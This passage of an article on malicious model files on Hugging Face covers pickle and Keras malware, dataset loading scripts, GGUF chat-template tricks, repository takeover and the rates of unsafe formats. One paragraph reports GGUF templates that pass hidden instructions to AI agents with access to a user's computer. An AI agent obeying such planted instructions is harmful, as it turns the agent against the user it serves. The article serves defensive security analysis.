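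Hugging Face scans every file whenever someone changes a repository, and warns visitors if it finds one unsafe. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, it usually leaves the file online for people to download at their own risk. Because there are so many false alarms, removing every flagged file would delete mostly harmless models. But users who see harmless models flagged may learn to ignore the warnings.

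### Malicious files in other formats

Removing pickle wouldn't stop malicious uploads. Besides the 15 malicious Keras models, Zhao and colleagues found nine malicious dataset loading scripts. Loading scripts are Python files that Hugging Face's dataset library ran automatically at the time. Only 6,578 datasets had one, so about one script in 730 was malicious. That is roughly six times the rate for repositories with pickle, though nine cases are too few for a precise comparison. Hugging Face was planning to require users' permission before the library ran such scripts.

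Attackers have used GGUF files too. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders in the November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public repositories. One uploader had hidden a remote-control program for Windows inside two of the models, and later changed their chat templates so that the models' output would prompt users to run a command that unpacked the program. The other three models had templates that could pass hidden instructions to an AI agent with access to the user's computer.

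The five models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The post's title describes these downloads as victims, but Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and a download alone did no harm.

Five in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000. This rate isn't comparable to the rate for pickles, because Düzgün was looking for malicious GGUF models and his denominator includes every repository on the hub. The scan does show that a safe-looking format doesn't guarantee a safe model. The template trick would also work with a safetensors model, so converting the weights to that format wouldn't prevent it.

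### Does prevalence matter if attacks are so rare?

According to evidence from 2024, more than 99.9% of repositories with pickle files had no known malware. Someone who loads a well-known model from its real owner is probably at little risk from the current file. A headline such as "45% of popular models use an unsafe format" can easily mislead readers into thinking that nearly half of those models are dangerous to download.

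But a low rate per repository doesn't guarantee few victims, because people don't pick repositories at random. One convincing fake can reach more people than dozens of obscure test files. *Security concerns rise as Hugging Face hosts malicious AI models* describes a fake model in the name of the genetic testing company 23andMe, with code that searched for passwords to Amazon's cloud service. People downloaded it thousands of times before Hugging Face removed it.

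A harmless file can also be replaced with a harmful one. Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker with a leaked access token could change the models in a respected account, or could register a name that a known organisation had given up. They list these as threats but don't count cases. HiddenLayer's 2024 attack on the conversion bot showed that anyone impersonating the bot could also have replaced other people's models. A program that always fetches the latest version would load the replacement the next time it started, while one that fetches a fixed Git commit would keep getting the old file.

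This is the best argument for counting harmless pickles, but it is incomplete, because someone who takes over a repository can also replace a safetensors file with a pickle. How much damage a takeover could do therefore depends on whether users' programs would accept a pickle and which loader they would open it with, rather than on the model's present format.

The prevalence of pickles determines how much people would lose by refusing them. In March 2025, a company that allowed only safetensors and GGUF would have had to convert or do without about a quarter of the popular repositories on Hugging Face. If it had instead made all its programs use PyTorch's restricted loader, it would have lost access to only about 4%, but it would have had to keep PyTorch up to date and find another way to handle files loaded without PyTorch.
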